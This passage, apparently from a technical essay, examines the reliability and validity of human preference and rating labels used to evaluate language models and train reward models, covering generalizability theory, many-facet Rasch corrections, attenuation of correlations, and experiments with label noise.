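With three prompts and two raters, the student × prompt component is divided by three, the student × rater component by two and the last component by six, which gives a relative coefficient of 0.74. Doubling the prompts raises it to 0.82, while doubling the raters raises it only to 0.78, because students' results vary more between prompts than between raters. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.85 in both cases because it assumes that doubling either one halves all the error.

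A developer can also decide not to generalise over a facet. If an investigator will always use the same three prompts, Brennan treats the prompts as fixed, and the coefficient for the same data rises from 0.74 to 0.88. A student's particular skill with those prompts then counts as part of the ability being measured. The higher coefficient applies only to those three prompts and gives no information about how the students would do on others.

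The same choice about annotators can determine whether an evaluation finds statistically significant differences between models. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all eight models on the same 290 sentences from 1 to 5, which produced 6,960 ratings. Of the 28 differences between pairs of models, 19 were statistically significant when the analysis treated these three people as the only ones whose opinion matters, but none were when it treated them as a sample of Bangla speakers.

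The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, but these differences in severity do not affect the ranking, because every annotator rated everything. The interaction between annotators and models does affect it, because annotators favoured different models. One annotator strongly favoured longer strings of emojis and another did not, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first to last depending on which annotator was left out. Rating more sentences does not average out this interaction, so Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that three annotators could never reach a coefficient of 0.80, and that reaching it with 290 sentences would take 27 annotators.

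Even the estimate of 27 annotators looks too low. It matches a calculation that treats the whole spread in the models' average scores as real differences, but annotators' disagreement about the models could account for all of that spread. The Stanford chapter on reliability describes a similar mistake, in which estimation error makes true differences look larger than they are. With the published mean squares, the standard formula gives a negative variance between models, which analysts normally treat as zero. The ratings therefore don't establish that any number of annotators would produce a dependable ranking.

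### What a choice cancels

When one annotator rates two responses to the same prompt, the difference between the ratings is

$$X_{1a} - X_{2a} = (R_1 - R_2) + (I_{1a} - I_{2a}) + (e_{1a} - e_{2a})$$

$R$ is a response's average over all annotators, $I$ is annotator $a$'s particular reaction to it, and $e$ is the remaining error. The annotator's severity drops out, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, and so does the prompt's difficulty, but reactions to particular responses remain. For example, if an annotator would otherwise rate two responses 3 and 5 but takes 3 points off the second for being a numbered list, the ratings become 3 and 2, and the annotator chooses the first response instead of the second.

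Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) state in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* that this cancellation requires judges to perceive differences in quality according to shared criteria. In their study, 23 teachers and examiners compared pairs of geography essays, and the resulting ranking of 564 essays had a reliability of 0.97. This is far higher than the figures for individual preference labels, but each essay was compared about 12 times and the software chose informative pairs. A response in a preference dataset may appear in only one comparison.

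Choices also remove some effects of the occasion. If an annotator is harsh all morning, both responses lose the same number of points and the choice between them stays the same. The choice can still change if the occasion affects what the annotator values, for instance if a tired person prefers the shorter response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that long periods of stressful work could shift annotators' preferences in this way, but they have no data showing that it happens. Testing this would require knowing who gave each label, when, and after what other work. The datasets available for RLHF research often include times, but they do not reliably identify annotators and usually lack their work histories.

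### What one label per pair cannot show

Using the components from the D study (0.30, 0.15 and 0.55), the following table shows which of them different sets of ratings could separate:

| Data | What a developer can estimate |
|---|---|
| One rating per response; each annotator rates many responses, assigned at random | Severity (0.15); everything else together (0.85) |
| Two ratings per response, from annotators who rate nothing else | Responses (0.30); everything else together (0.70) |
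| Several annotators rate every response once | Responses (0.30); severity (0.15); interaction and residual together (0.55) |
| Several annotators rate every response on two separate days | All of these, with the 0.55 split into lasting tastes and everything else |

The variance in choices is harder to decompose. An annotator's severity cancels out when they compare two responses, but real differences between pairs still have to be separated from annotators' tastes and momentary error. If the developer randomises which response appears first, about half the labels favour the first one, and the variance of a label is 0.25 whether annotators agree perfectly or choose at random. With one label per pair, the labels alone are not enough to determine how much of that variance comes from each source.

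Having several annotators label each pair solves part of the problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) cites MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 as datasets whose multiple labels reveal many split votes. But as with the 70% majorities, only repeat labels from the same people can distinguish lasting differences in preference from individual annotators' wavering.

A statistical model can replace some of the missing data with assumptions. Liu and colleagues describe preference models that give each annotator a "rationality" parameter, which represents how closely that person's choices follow a reward shared by all annotators. This parameter can reduce the weight of a careless annotator's labels. But the model may also assign low rationality to a careful annotator with unusual tastes, because a single number per person cannot represent differences in taste.

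### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory estimates how much annotators differ overall, while the many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each one is and adjusts the scores. John Linacre introduced it in 1989. It extends the Rasch model by adding a term for each annotator's severity. For response $n$, quality $i$ (such as accuracy or clarity), annotator $j$ and rating $k$, the formula is

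$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k)$$

The left side is the log of the odds that the annotator gives a rating of $k$ instead of the rating just below it. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on quality $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of reaching rating $k$. All four are in logits, the units of log odds. If $\theta_n$ is 1 and $\delta_i$ and $\tau_k$ are 0, an annotator of average severity who is deciding between the two ratings gives the higher one 73% of the time, and an annotator with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time.

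*Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Eckes, 2009), a Council of Europe guide for language examiners, applies the model to a German writing test scored by 18 raters. Despite extensive training, the raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. By the model's estimate, the harshest rater would give an average essay 3.00 and the most lenient would give it 4.23, a difference of more than one level on a four-level scale. Eckes reports that training can make raters more consistent with themselves but is unlikely to make them equally severe.

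Raw averages can hide differences in how strict raters are. Two of the raters gave similar average scores, 3.45 and 3.48, but the first had better essays to mark. The model estimates that they would have averaged 3.15 and 3.94 on comparable essays.

Annotators also differ in ways that one severity number does not capture. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) covers four other effects: centrality (staying near the middle of the scale), randomness, halo (letting a general impression affect every rating) and severity that depends on who or what the rater is judging. Centrality makes good responses look worse and bad ones look better, so a constant correction cannot remove it. One solution is to give each annotator separate thresholds $\tau$, so that someone who rarely gives a 1 or a 7 does not distort the estimates of quality. Jin and Eckes (2022)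 found that infit, a standard statistic for how far a rater's scores depart from the model's predictions, is unsuitable for detecting centrality.

### Correcting OpenAI's summarisation ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet model to 6,312 ratings of news article summaries by 15 annotators. The ratings came from OpenAI's early work on using human feedback to train models to summarise text. The summaries came from 19 sources (called "policies" in the dataset): 17 versions of language models, human-written reference summaries, and the first three sentences of each article. Annotators scored coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7.

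The correction changed which models came out on top:

- By raw average, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, ranked above a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback came next.
- A Rasch-type model without annotator effects moved the human-feedback model up to second place, just below T5.
- After adjustment for annotators, that model and a 1.3-billion-parameter one also trained with human feedback scored above all the other models and above the human-written summaries.

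Models with no training in summarisation stayed near the bottom throughout. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to differences in which annotators rated which models. Some of the larger human-feedback model's ratings came from R10, a severe annotator who kept to the middle of the scale. For the models with no summarisation training, annotators' estimated severities were spread fairly evenly around zero. The researchers conclude that raw averages could lead a developer to select the wrong model.

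The results show that the adjustment can change a decision, but they are weaker evidence that the new ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each policy, and the model estimates an annotator's severity only relative to the other annotators in the same analysis. Analysts usually set the average severity in each analysis to zero. If they do this separately for two policies, and one had only harsh annotators, the harshness those annotators share lowers that policy's quality score instead of appearing in the severity estimates. Correcting for this shared harshness would require a common reference across the analyses.

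A separate analysis for each policy also makes it hard to interpret an annotator's severity. If R10 gives one model's summaries low ratings, R10 may be harsh in general or may dislike that model's style. Only R10's ratings of other models can show which. Adjusting for severity makes sense if R10 is harsh in general, but could remove a legitimate opinion if R10 dislikes the style. A single analysis of all 19 policies, with one severity per annotator, would use R10's ratings of other models. Checking the corrected ranking against new annotators would also help. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

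### What these corrections assume

A developer can compare two annotators' severity only if they rated some of the same responses or a chain of other annotators links their ratings. If annotators 1 and 2 share one set of responses and annotators 3 and 4 share another, low scores in the first set could mean harsh annotators or poor responses. A small overlap can be enough. In Eckes's data, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' batches. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups, with no way to compare severity between them.

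The same approach works for large crowds. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a hate-speech dataset in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 comments. The scale is based on 70 reference comments that each received more than 200 annotations, and Sachdeva and Boudol later placed AI judges on the same scale. A preference project could similarly give every annotator the same small set of responses.

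The basic model also assumes that responses differ along one dimension. If some annotators care about accuracy and others about warmth, a single severity per person cannot describe their disagreement. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested this assumption and found that ratings of the four qualities rose and fell together closely enough to treat them as one, with coefficient alpha averaging 0.85 across the policies. This is limited support, because halo can also produce a high alpha, and the instructions told annotators that "overall quality" could include the other three qualities.

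Severity must also stay constant, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that it can drift over time and needs monitoring. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common versions of the model for assuming that a rater is equally severe with everyone they judge, regardless of the order of rating. A developer can check for drift by mixing previously rated responses into later batches.

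None of these methods can detect a bias that all annotators share. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.30 response variance in the D study comes from all annotators preferring longer responses regardless of quality. With enough annotators, the coefficient approaches 1, although a third of the variance in the averages still reflects length. The many-facet model would likewise count this preference as part of each response's quality, $\theta_n$. To find such a bias, a developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as pairs of responses that differ in length but are known to be equally good.

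## What unreliable labels do to a reward model

Developers use human labels both to train reward models and to test them. Random errors in test labels make a reward model look worse than it is, while random errors in training labels reduce how much the model learns from each label.

### How error lowers a correlation

If the errors in two sets of scores are independent of each other and of the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance but inflate both standard deviations. The observed correlation is therefore lower than the correlation between true scores. Psychometricians call this attenuation:

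$$r_{XY} = \rho_{T_XT_Y}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

The observed correlation between two measures is $r_{XY} = \rho_{T_XT_Y}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$, where $\rho_{T_XT_Y}$ is the correlation between their true scores and $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are their reliabilities. Suppose a reward model's true scores correlate at 0.80 with the true scores of the responses. One annotator's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, and the reward model's scores have a reliability of 0.90 because they would change a little if the developer retrained it. The observed correlation is then 0.80 × √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.48.

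If the errors in a set of ratings are independent of those in another measure, the correlation between the two cannot exceed $\sqrt{R_X}$, where $R_X$ is the reliability of the ratings. This limit holds even if the true scores correlate perfectly and the other measure has no error. Ratings with a reliability of 0.40 therefore can't correlate above 0.63 with any such measure. Averaging six annotators' ratings raises the limit to 0.89.

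A developer can also run the formula backwards, dividing 0.48 by 0.60 to recover the 0.80. The result depends on which reliability the developer uses. Retesting the same annotators would give a reliability of 0.60, because a retest counts their personal tastes as true score, and the corrected correlation would then be only 0.65.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests a model that predicts how safe streets look to people. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.26 with average human ratings. A single rating has an estimated reliability of 0.138, and noise in the averages limits the correlation a model could reach to 0.737. The model reaches a little over a third of that limit, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its poor result.

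### From agreement to a limit on accuracy

For choices between two responses, agreement gives a similar limit. If each annotator is right with probability $q$ and their errors are independent, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

| Agreement between two annotators | One annotator is right | A majority of three is right |
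|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 85% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |

At 73% agreement, a perfect reward model scores about 84% against single labels, because the other 16% of the labels are wrong. It scores 93% against the majority vote of three labels.

A reward model's measured accuracy is lowered both by its own errors and by the annotators'. *TripScore* (2025), on training models to plan travel, separates the two for a task with three possible labels. Pairs of annotators agreed on 71.7% of items, which implies that each annotator was right 83.9% of the time. A model that matched their labels 60.3% of the time was therefore right about 69% of the time. The same assumptions predict that three annotators will all agree on 59.2% of items, close to the observed 59.0%. This match gives only limited support to the assumptions, because 71.7% agreement between pairs already forces the three-way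 figure to be at least 57.5%. With only two possible labels, pairwise agreement would determine the three-way figure completely.

The 84% also assumes that every pair is equally difficult. At the other extreme, if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could score above 73% against single labels. So if annotators are interchangeable, 73% agreement puts the best possible score between 73% and 84%.

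Correlated errors are worse, because agreement rates don't reveal them. Suppose annotators are right 84% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but on the tenth a common misconception leads 84% of them to choose the worse response. Two annotators agree 73% of the time on both kinds of pair. A perfectly accurate reward model scores 77% against single labels, while one that has learned the misconception scores 84%. Adding annotators makes the labels on the affected pairs worse, since a majority of three is right on only 7% of them, compared with 16% for a single annotator.

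Some questions have no right answer. If 84% of people would rather visit a zoo than go shopping, the other 16% have made no mistake, and better annotators would not raise the limit. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of annotators that allows for this. An annotator pays attention with probability $\eta$ and then chooses the first response with probability $p$, the share of the population that prefers it. Otherwise the annotator picks at random, so the overall chance of choosing the first response is $\eta p + (1-\eta)/2$. An 84% majority, like the 70% majorities, can therefore reflect either guessing or real differences in preference.

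### A ceiling for graphic design

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) estimated such a limit for graphic design. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. Nine existing models matched the panel's majority on 50% to 54% of pairs. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, which the researchers compared with a "single-rater ceiling" of 0.741.

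They describe this ceiling as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the number is too high for that. Their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so a designer's own vote helps to form the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 by this formula. (*TASTE* lists 0.625 for random raters, which is actually how often random votes split 3–2.) The published splits are enough to work out what the description calls for, counting a tie among the other four as half:

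| Votes | Share of pairs | Published formula | One designer against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The trained model therefore already does about as well as a typical designer, although the model is compared with a majority of five and the designer with a majority of four.

However, an ideal model could predict the labels better than a typical designer. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses a leave-one-out ceiling for human-level performance and a separate ceiling, based on the intraclass correlation, for an ideal model that predicts the true rating without any annotator's noise. In *TASTE*, the vote splits imply that two designers agreed 58% of the time. If all pairs were equally difficult, each designer would be right 69%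 of the time and a majority of five 83% of the time, so an ideal model could score up to 83%. Zhu and colleagues treat any accuracy above 78% as a likely sign of leaked test data, which may be too strict.

The problem with 0.741 comes from using the same votes twice. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and testing models against the other. Under this procedure, a score that still exceeds the ceiling is a sign of a leak, an underestimated ceiling or a mismatch between the two calculations, and can't be claimed as superhuman performance.

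### Random flips and systematic error

In training, the simplest kind of noise reverses a fixed share $f$ of labels at random. A preference of $p$ then appears in the data as

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-2f)\,p$$

With 16% of labels flipped, Bradley–Terry gaps shrink as follows:

| True preference | True gap | Preference in the data | Gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
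| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 1.61 |

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the majority still favors the same response, and stronger preferences still look stronger. But larger gaps in reward shrink proportionally more, because no majority in the data can exceed 84%.

This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of responses that annotators never compared directly. Suppose response B scores 4.6 below response A, and response D scores 3.0 below A, so D is better than B. If annotators compare A with B directly, the gap shrinks to 1.6. If they compare A with D only through an intermediate response, in two steps of 1.5, each step shrinks to 0.92 and the total is 1.85. D now appears worse than B, and more labels on the same pairs would not correct the order. A developer who knows the flip rate can avoid the problem by fitting $f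 + (1-2f)\Lambda(\text{gap})$ instead of the usual $\Lambda(\text{gap})$.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only needs to rank them correctly, so unreliable labels may not matter for this use if they leave the order unchanged. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model also uses the size of the gaps between the responses' scores. If all the gaps shrank by the same factor, the developer could compensate with a smaller penalty, but no single penalty would correct for gaps that shrank by different factors.

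Systematic error doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose response A is better than B by 0.5, but an irrelevant feature that all the annotators like adds 0.9 to B. About 60% of them will choose B. The standard error of that figure is 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000, so the extra labels only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

Real errors probably lie between these cases. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models label flips whose probability depends on the prompt and on how the two responses compare. Even if annotators err more often on difficult pairs, a large enough dataset gives the right order for every pair on which they choose the better response more than half the time. It gives the wrong order for pairs on which they err more than half the time.

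### Experiments with added noise

Flips also make each label less informative. For close pairs, flipping a fraction $f$ of the labels multiplies the number needed to detect a preference by $1/(1-2f)^2$. Detection takes 2.2 times as many labels with 16% flips, 6 times with 30%, 25 times with 40% and 100 times with 45%. This suggests that training will tolerate moderate noise and then deteriorate quickly as noise increases.

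*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the effect of wrong preference labels in summarisation and dialogue. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote the responses, and a much larger reward model supplied the "correct" preferences. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of these preferences and trained the language model on them with direct preference optimisation. The same reward model then compared the language model's new responses with those from before training, and the win rate was how often it preferred the new ones. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the responses at 45% noise but made them worse at 50%.

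Whether the errors were spread at random or concentrated on close pairs made no significant difference. But under every kind of noise tested, the better response was still more likely to be chosen, so the result doesn't extend to systematic error. The reward model had also learned from human preferences, so mistakes that the original annotators shared counted as correct. Discarding low-confidence pairs helped against some types of noise, but a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help.

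More recent work gives similar results with a larger model. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2, in which annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response. They replaced some labels with random draws from the seven possible levels. Three of the seven favour the wrong response, which gives the approximate figures in the middle column:

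| Labels replaced | Labels now favouring the wrong response | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

The paper also reports that the model is robust to "systematic shift noise", since its accuracy was 84.6% with every label moved by one level. This noise isn't systematic in the usual sense, because each label moved up or down with equal probability, so the errors average out. A one-level move can also turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse the preference.

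Experiments that flip preference labels add noise to data that already contains errors. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that preference accuracy on Anthropic's data fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as added flips rose from 0% to 40%, and notes that the original labels contain errors. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels would make 43% wrong.

The best training method can also depend on how many labels are wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* compared methods on 40,000 simulated labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether a response wins did better at higher error rates.

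### Disputed labels in real datasets

Nobody knows the error rate of a real preference dataset, because measuring it would require knowing the right answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset are noise. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the company's crowdworkers 37% of the time. The crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% only if the researchers were never wrong. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each would be wrong about 25% of the time.

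Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the labels in the same dataset against a committee of eight reward models. No model agreed with the human label for 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three did for another 18.7%. Over a quarter of the labels therefore had little or no support from the models, and this share was higher in the harmlessness data (39%) than in the helpfulness data (21%).

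The reward models in a committee can share biases, so the researchers also had three people relabel 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" among the options. Some original labels were wrong. For a question about what to buy a dog for Christmas, the annotator had preferred a response that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and toys. When every model in the committee contradicted the original label and the new annotators agreed with the committee, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to mislabelling. When the new annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling accounted for only 2%, and most of the rest came from subjective questions or from different criteria and thresholds. A label with low support from the committee may therefore be a mistake or reflect legitimate disagreement.

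A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data, as judged by GPT-4. Some of that gain may have come from bringing the data closer to GPT-4's own preferences.

Removing every disputed pair may not improve a reward model. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built four training sets of 2,000 summary comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one chosen at random. On 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, the reward model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the least accurate. These results are consistent with the idea that near-ties carry little information, but that a model trained only on easy pairs does not learn finer distinctions.

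Scores from the reward model trained on the balanced set had a correlation of 0.74 with experts' ratings of relevance, compared with 0.51 for the high-agreement set. For factual consistency, the high-agreement set did much better, at 0.75 compared with 0.35. Selecting by agreement can therefore change which qualities the reward model measures, as well as how much noise it learns from.

### More pairs or more labels per pair

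A developer who can afford 12,000 labels could label 12,000 pairs once or 4,000 pairs three times. If annotators are right 84% of the time, the majority of three is right 93% of the time. For close pairs, the information in a label is roughly proportional to $(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the probability that the label is correct. The 12,000 single labels therefore carry about as much information as 12,000 × 0.68² ≈ 5,500 error-free labels, and the 4,000 majority labels about as much as 4,000 × 0.86² ≈ 3,000. Single labels also cover three times as many prompts.

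Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a related result for tests. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is best for finding the better of two classifiers. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception. The result can fail if label errors favour the worse classifier or if new items are expensive. In the rough calculation above, three labels per pair become better once producing a new pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as labelling it, which is plausible when experts have to write the prompts.

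For training, most of the evidence favours spreading labels across many examples over collecting several labels for each of fewer examples, though not in every case. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, prove that labelling many examples once is better when annotators' accuracy exceeds a threshold, and confirm it on image datasets. Their method estimates each annotator's accuracy from how often the annotator disagrees with the trained model, which works even with one label per image. Lin, Mausam and Weld find that single labels often train better classifiers, depending on annotators' accuracy, the budget and how complex a pattern the classifier can learn. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how panels will label emotions, finds that spreading labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 budget settings. None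 of these studies used preference data.

Some tests need many annotators per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated comparisons between models, accounting for how each annotator behaves across items. On one dataset, the best number of annotators per item rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation included this behaviour. As with the emoji ratings, adding items does not average out annotators' consistent preferences.

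A developer may also be able to buy better labels instead of more of them. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared labels costing $0.10 with high-quality ones costing $1 on five question-answering tasks. Cheap labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, high-quality labels alone were best above $1,024, and a mixture was best for much of the range between. Once a model has enough examples, it gains little from more of them, and errors in the labels matter more.

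Adding more data can also fail to help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs produced steady gains. Randomly flipped labels probably don't explain this on their own, since their effects should largely average out over so many pairs. Systematic errors, or pairs with little relevance to the test, seem more likely explanations.

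Another option is to have annotators compare responses that differ more. In a model from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, doubling the spread in quality among responses to a prompt raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%, with the same annotators. In the paper's experiments, comparing responses to different prompts also produced better reward models, because those responses differ more. The annotators in these experiments were reward models, though, and people may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and tax advice.

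If every pair is labeled only once, a developer cannot measure agreement. Of the 12,000 labels, the developer could use 10,500 to label that many pairs once and the other 1,500 to label 500 more pairs three times each. If agreement is near 73%, the developer could estimate it from those 500 pairs to within about 3 percentage points. The training data would then contain 1,000 fewer pairs than if every pair were labeled once.

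## What validity means and what counts as evidence for it

Labels are valid if they measure what a developer takes them to measure. Agreement and retest figures alone cannot establish validity, because perfectly reliable labels may still measure only the length of the responses.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists once called a test valid if it measured what it was supposed to measure. *Validity* (Bandalos, 2018) shows the weakness of that definition with an invented test of extroversion. The test's developer defines extroversion as speaking in a loud voice and asks people how loudly they speak. The test measures what its developer claims, but it would be a poor way to choose telemarketers. A later definition called a test valid if it correlated with an accepted measure of the same attribute, but most psychological attributes had no such measure.

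The most influential current definition of validity comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use. Furr's textbook uses the same framework. Under this framework, a test is not valid or invalid in itself. Scores on a third-grade spelling test may be good evidence of which pupils need more spelling practice but poor evidence of the pupils' intelligence.

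Labels also allow several interpretations. Suppose that most annotators choose response A over response B. A developer could draw at least four conclusions, and each rests on a further assumption:

| Conclusion | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Similar annotators with the same instructions would also tend to choose A | The labels are reliable and the sample is large enough |
| A is more helpful to the person who wrote the prompt | Annotators can tell what would help someone else |
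| Training on such labels makes a model more helpful | The reward model learns what makes A helpful, from prompts like those of real users |
| Training on such labels aligns a model with human values | The annotators represent the people whose values matter |

Evidence of validity for one use does not automatically apply to another. If a company trains a medical assistant on labels that a laboratory collected for a general assistant, the *Standards* make the company responsible for justifying the new use.

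A measure's name is not evidence of what it measures. In 1989 Cliff used the term "nominalistic fallacy" for the assumption that a test measures something because of its name. Training a reward model on a column headed "helpfulness" does not make the model's output a measure of helpfulness.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) describes two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as when annotators judge code by reading it without checking whether it runs. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something else, such as the layout of a response, affects the scores. Both problems can affect the same label.

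What counts as irrelevant depends on how the developer defines the construct, so nobody can tell whether a label is contaminated until the developer has defined it. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power" in American teaching standards. Warmth contaminates a helpfulness label if "helpful" means informative, but not if it includes comforting people.

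### Content and response processes

The *Standards* describe five kinds of evidence: the content of the measure, the processes people use to respond, its internal structure, its associations with other variables, and the consequences of its use. They all contribute to a single judgement about an interpretation, and a modest interpretation may not need all five.

Content evidence concerns whether a measure covers its construct. Test developers often draw up a grid of topics and skills, then ask experts to match each question to a cell. A developer of preference data could make a similar grid, with types of request (code, medical questions, essays) as rows and facets of helpfulness (accuracy, completeness, clarity) as columns. Experts would match each comparison to its type of request and to the facets on which the two responses differ. If no medical comparison involves a difference in accuracy,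 a reward model cannot learn from the dataset that accuracy matters in medicine.

This kind of review requires a definition of the construct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses 2022 work by DeepMind in which annotators judged whether responses broke specific rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. Outsiders can inspect a list of rules and notice what is missing, which they can't do with the deliberately vague instructions about "quality" that Dsouza and Kovatchev gave their students.

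Evidence about response processes helps show whether annotators used the intended criteria, which good coverage cannot establish. The *Standards* call for this evidence about judges as well as people taking tests. For example, someone marking an essay's content should not be influenced by the handwriting. To find out how annotators decide, a developer can track their eye movements, record how long they take or ask them to think aloud. Reading two 600-word responses takes about five minutes at ordinary speed, so an annotator who submits a label after 20 seconds probably skimmed them. Yeh and colleagues' relabelling of disputed pairs also provides some evidence about annotators' criteria.

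People's explanations of their choices may be rationalisations, so experiments provide stronger evidence. In the South African comparison, the preferred response was accurate, but it was also longer and more courteous. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer it, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 2.2. Accuracy might contribute 2.0 of that gap and style 0.2, or the other way round, and the original pair cannot show which. The developer could swap the names, so that the short response correctly names Ramaphosa and the long, courteous one names Zuma. If the two contributions simply add, the results would be very different:

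| Contribution of accuracy | Contribution of style | Prefer the correct response in the original pair | Prefer the correct response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 90% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 90% | 14% |

Editing a response is much easier than changing a person. Psychologists can rarely run such a clean experiment, because they cannot change someone's working memory and leave everything else about them the same.

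### Internal structure

When annotators judge several qualities separately, the correlations between those judgements should match the developer's theory of the construct. Bandalos gives an example of nine questions in three groups, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 within groups and 0.10 to 0.30 between them. This pattern suggests three dimensions. If helpfulness is a single quality, as a developer might claim, ratings of accuracy, completeness and clarity should all correlate with one another at about the same level.

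Coyne argues that helpfulness is not a single construct, citing the HelpSteer dataset, which has separate ratings for attributes including correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. But asking for separate ratings does not guarantee that annotators distinguish the qualities. In OpenAI's summarisation data, ratings of four qualities were correlated, perhaps because good summaries tend to be good in every way, or because annotators' overall impression of a summary influenced each rating (a halo effect). A developer could test this by including responses that are clear but false, or accurate but badly organised. If the ratings are still correlated, annotators are probably recording a general impression.

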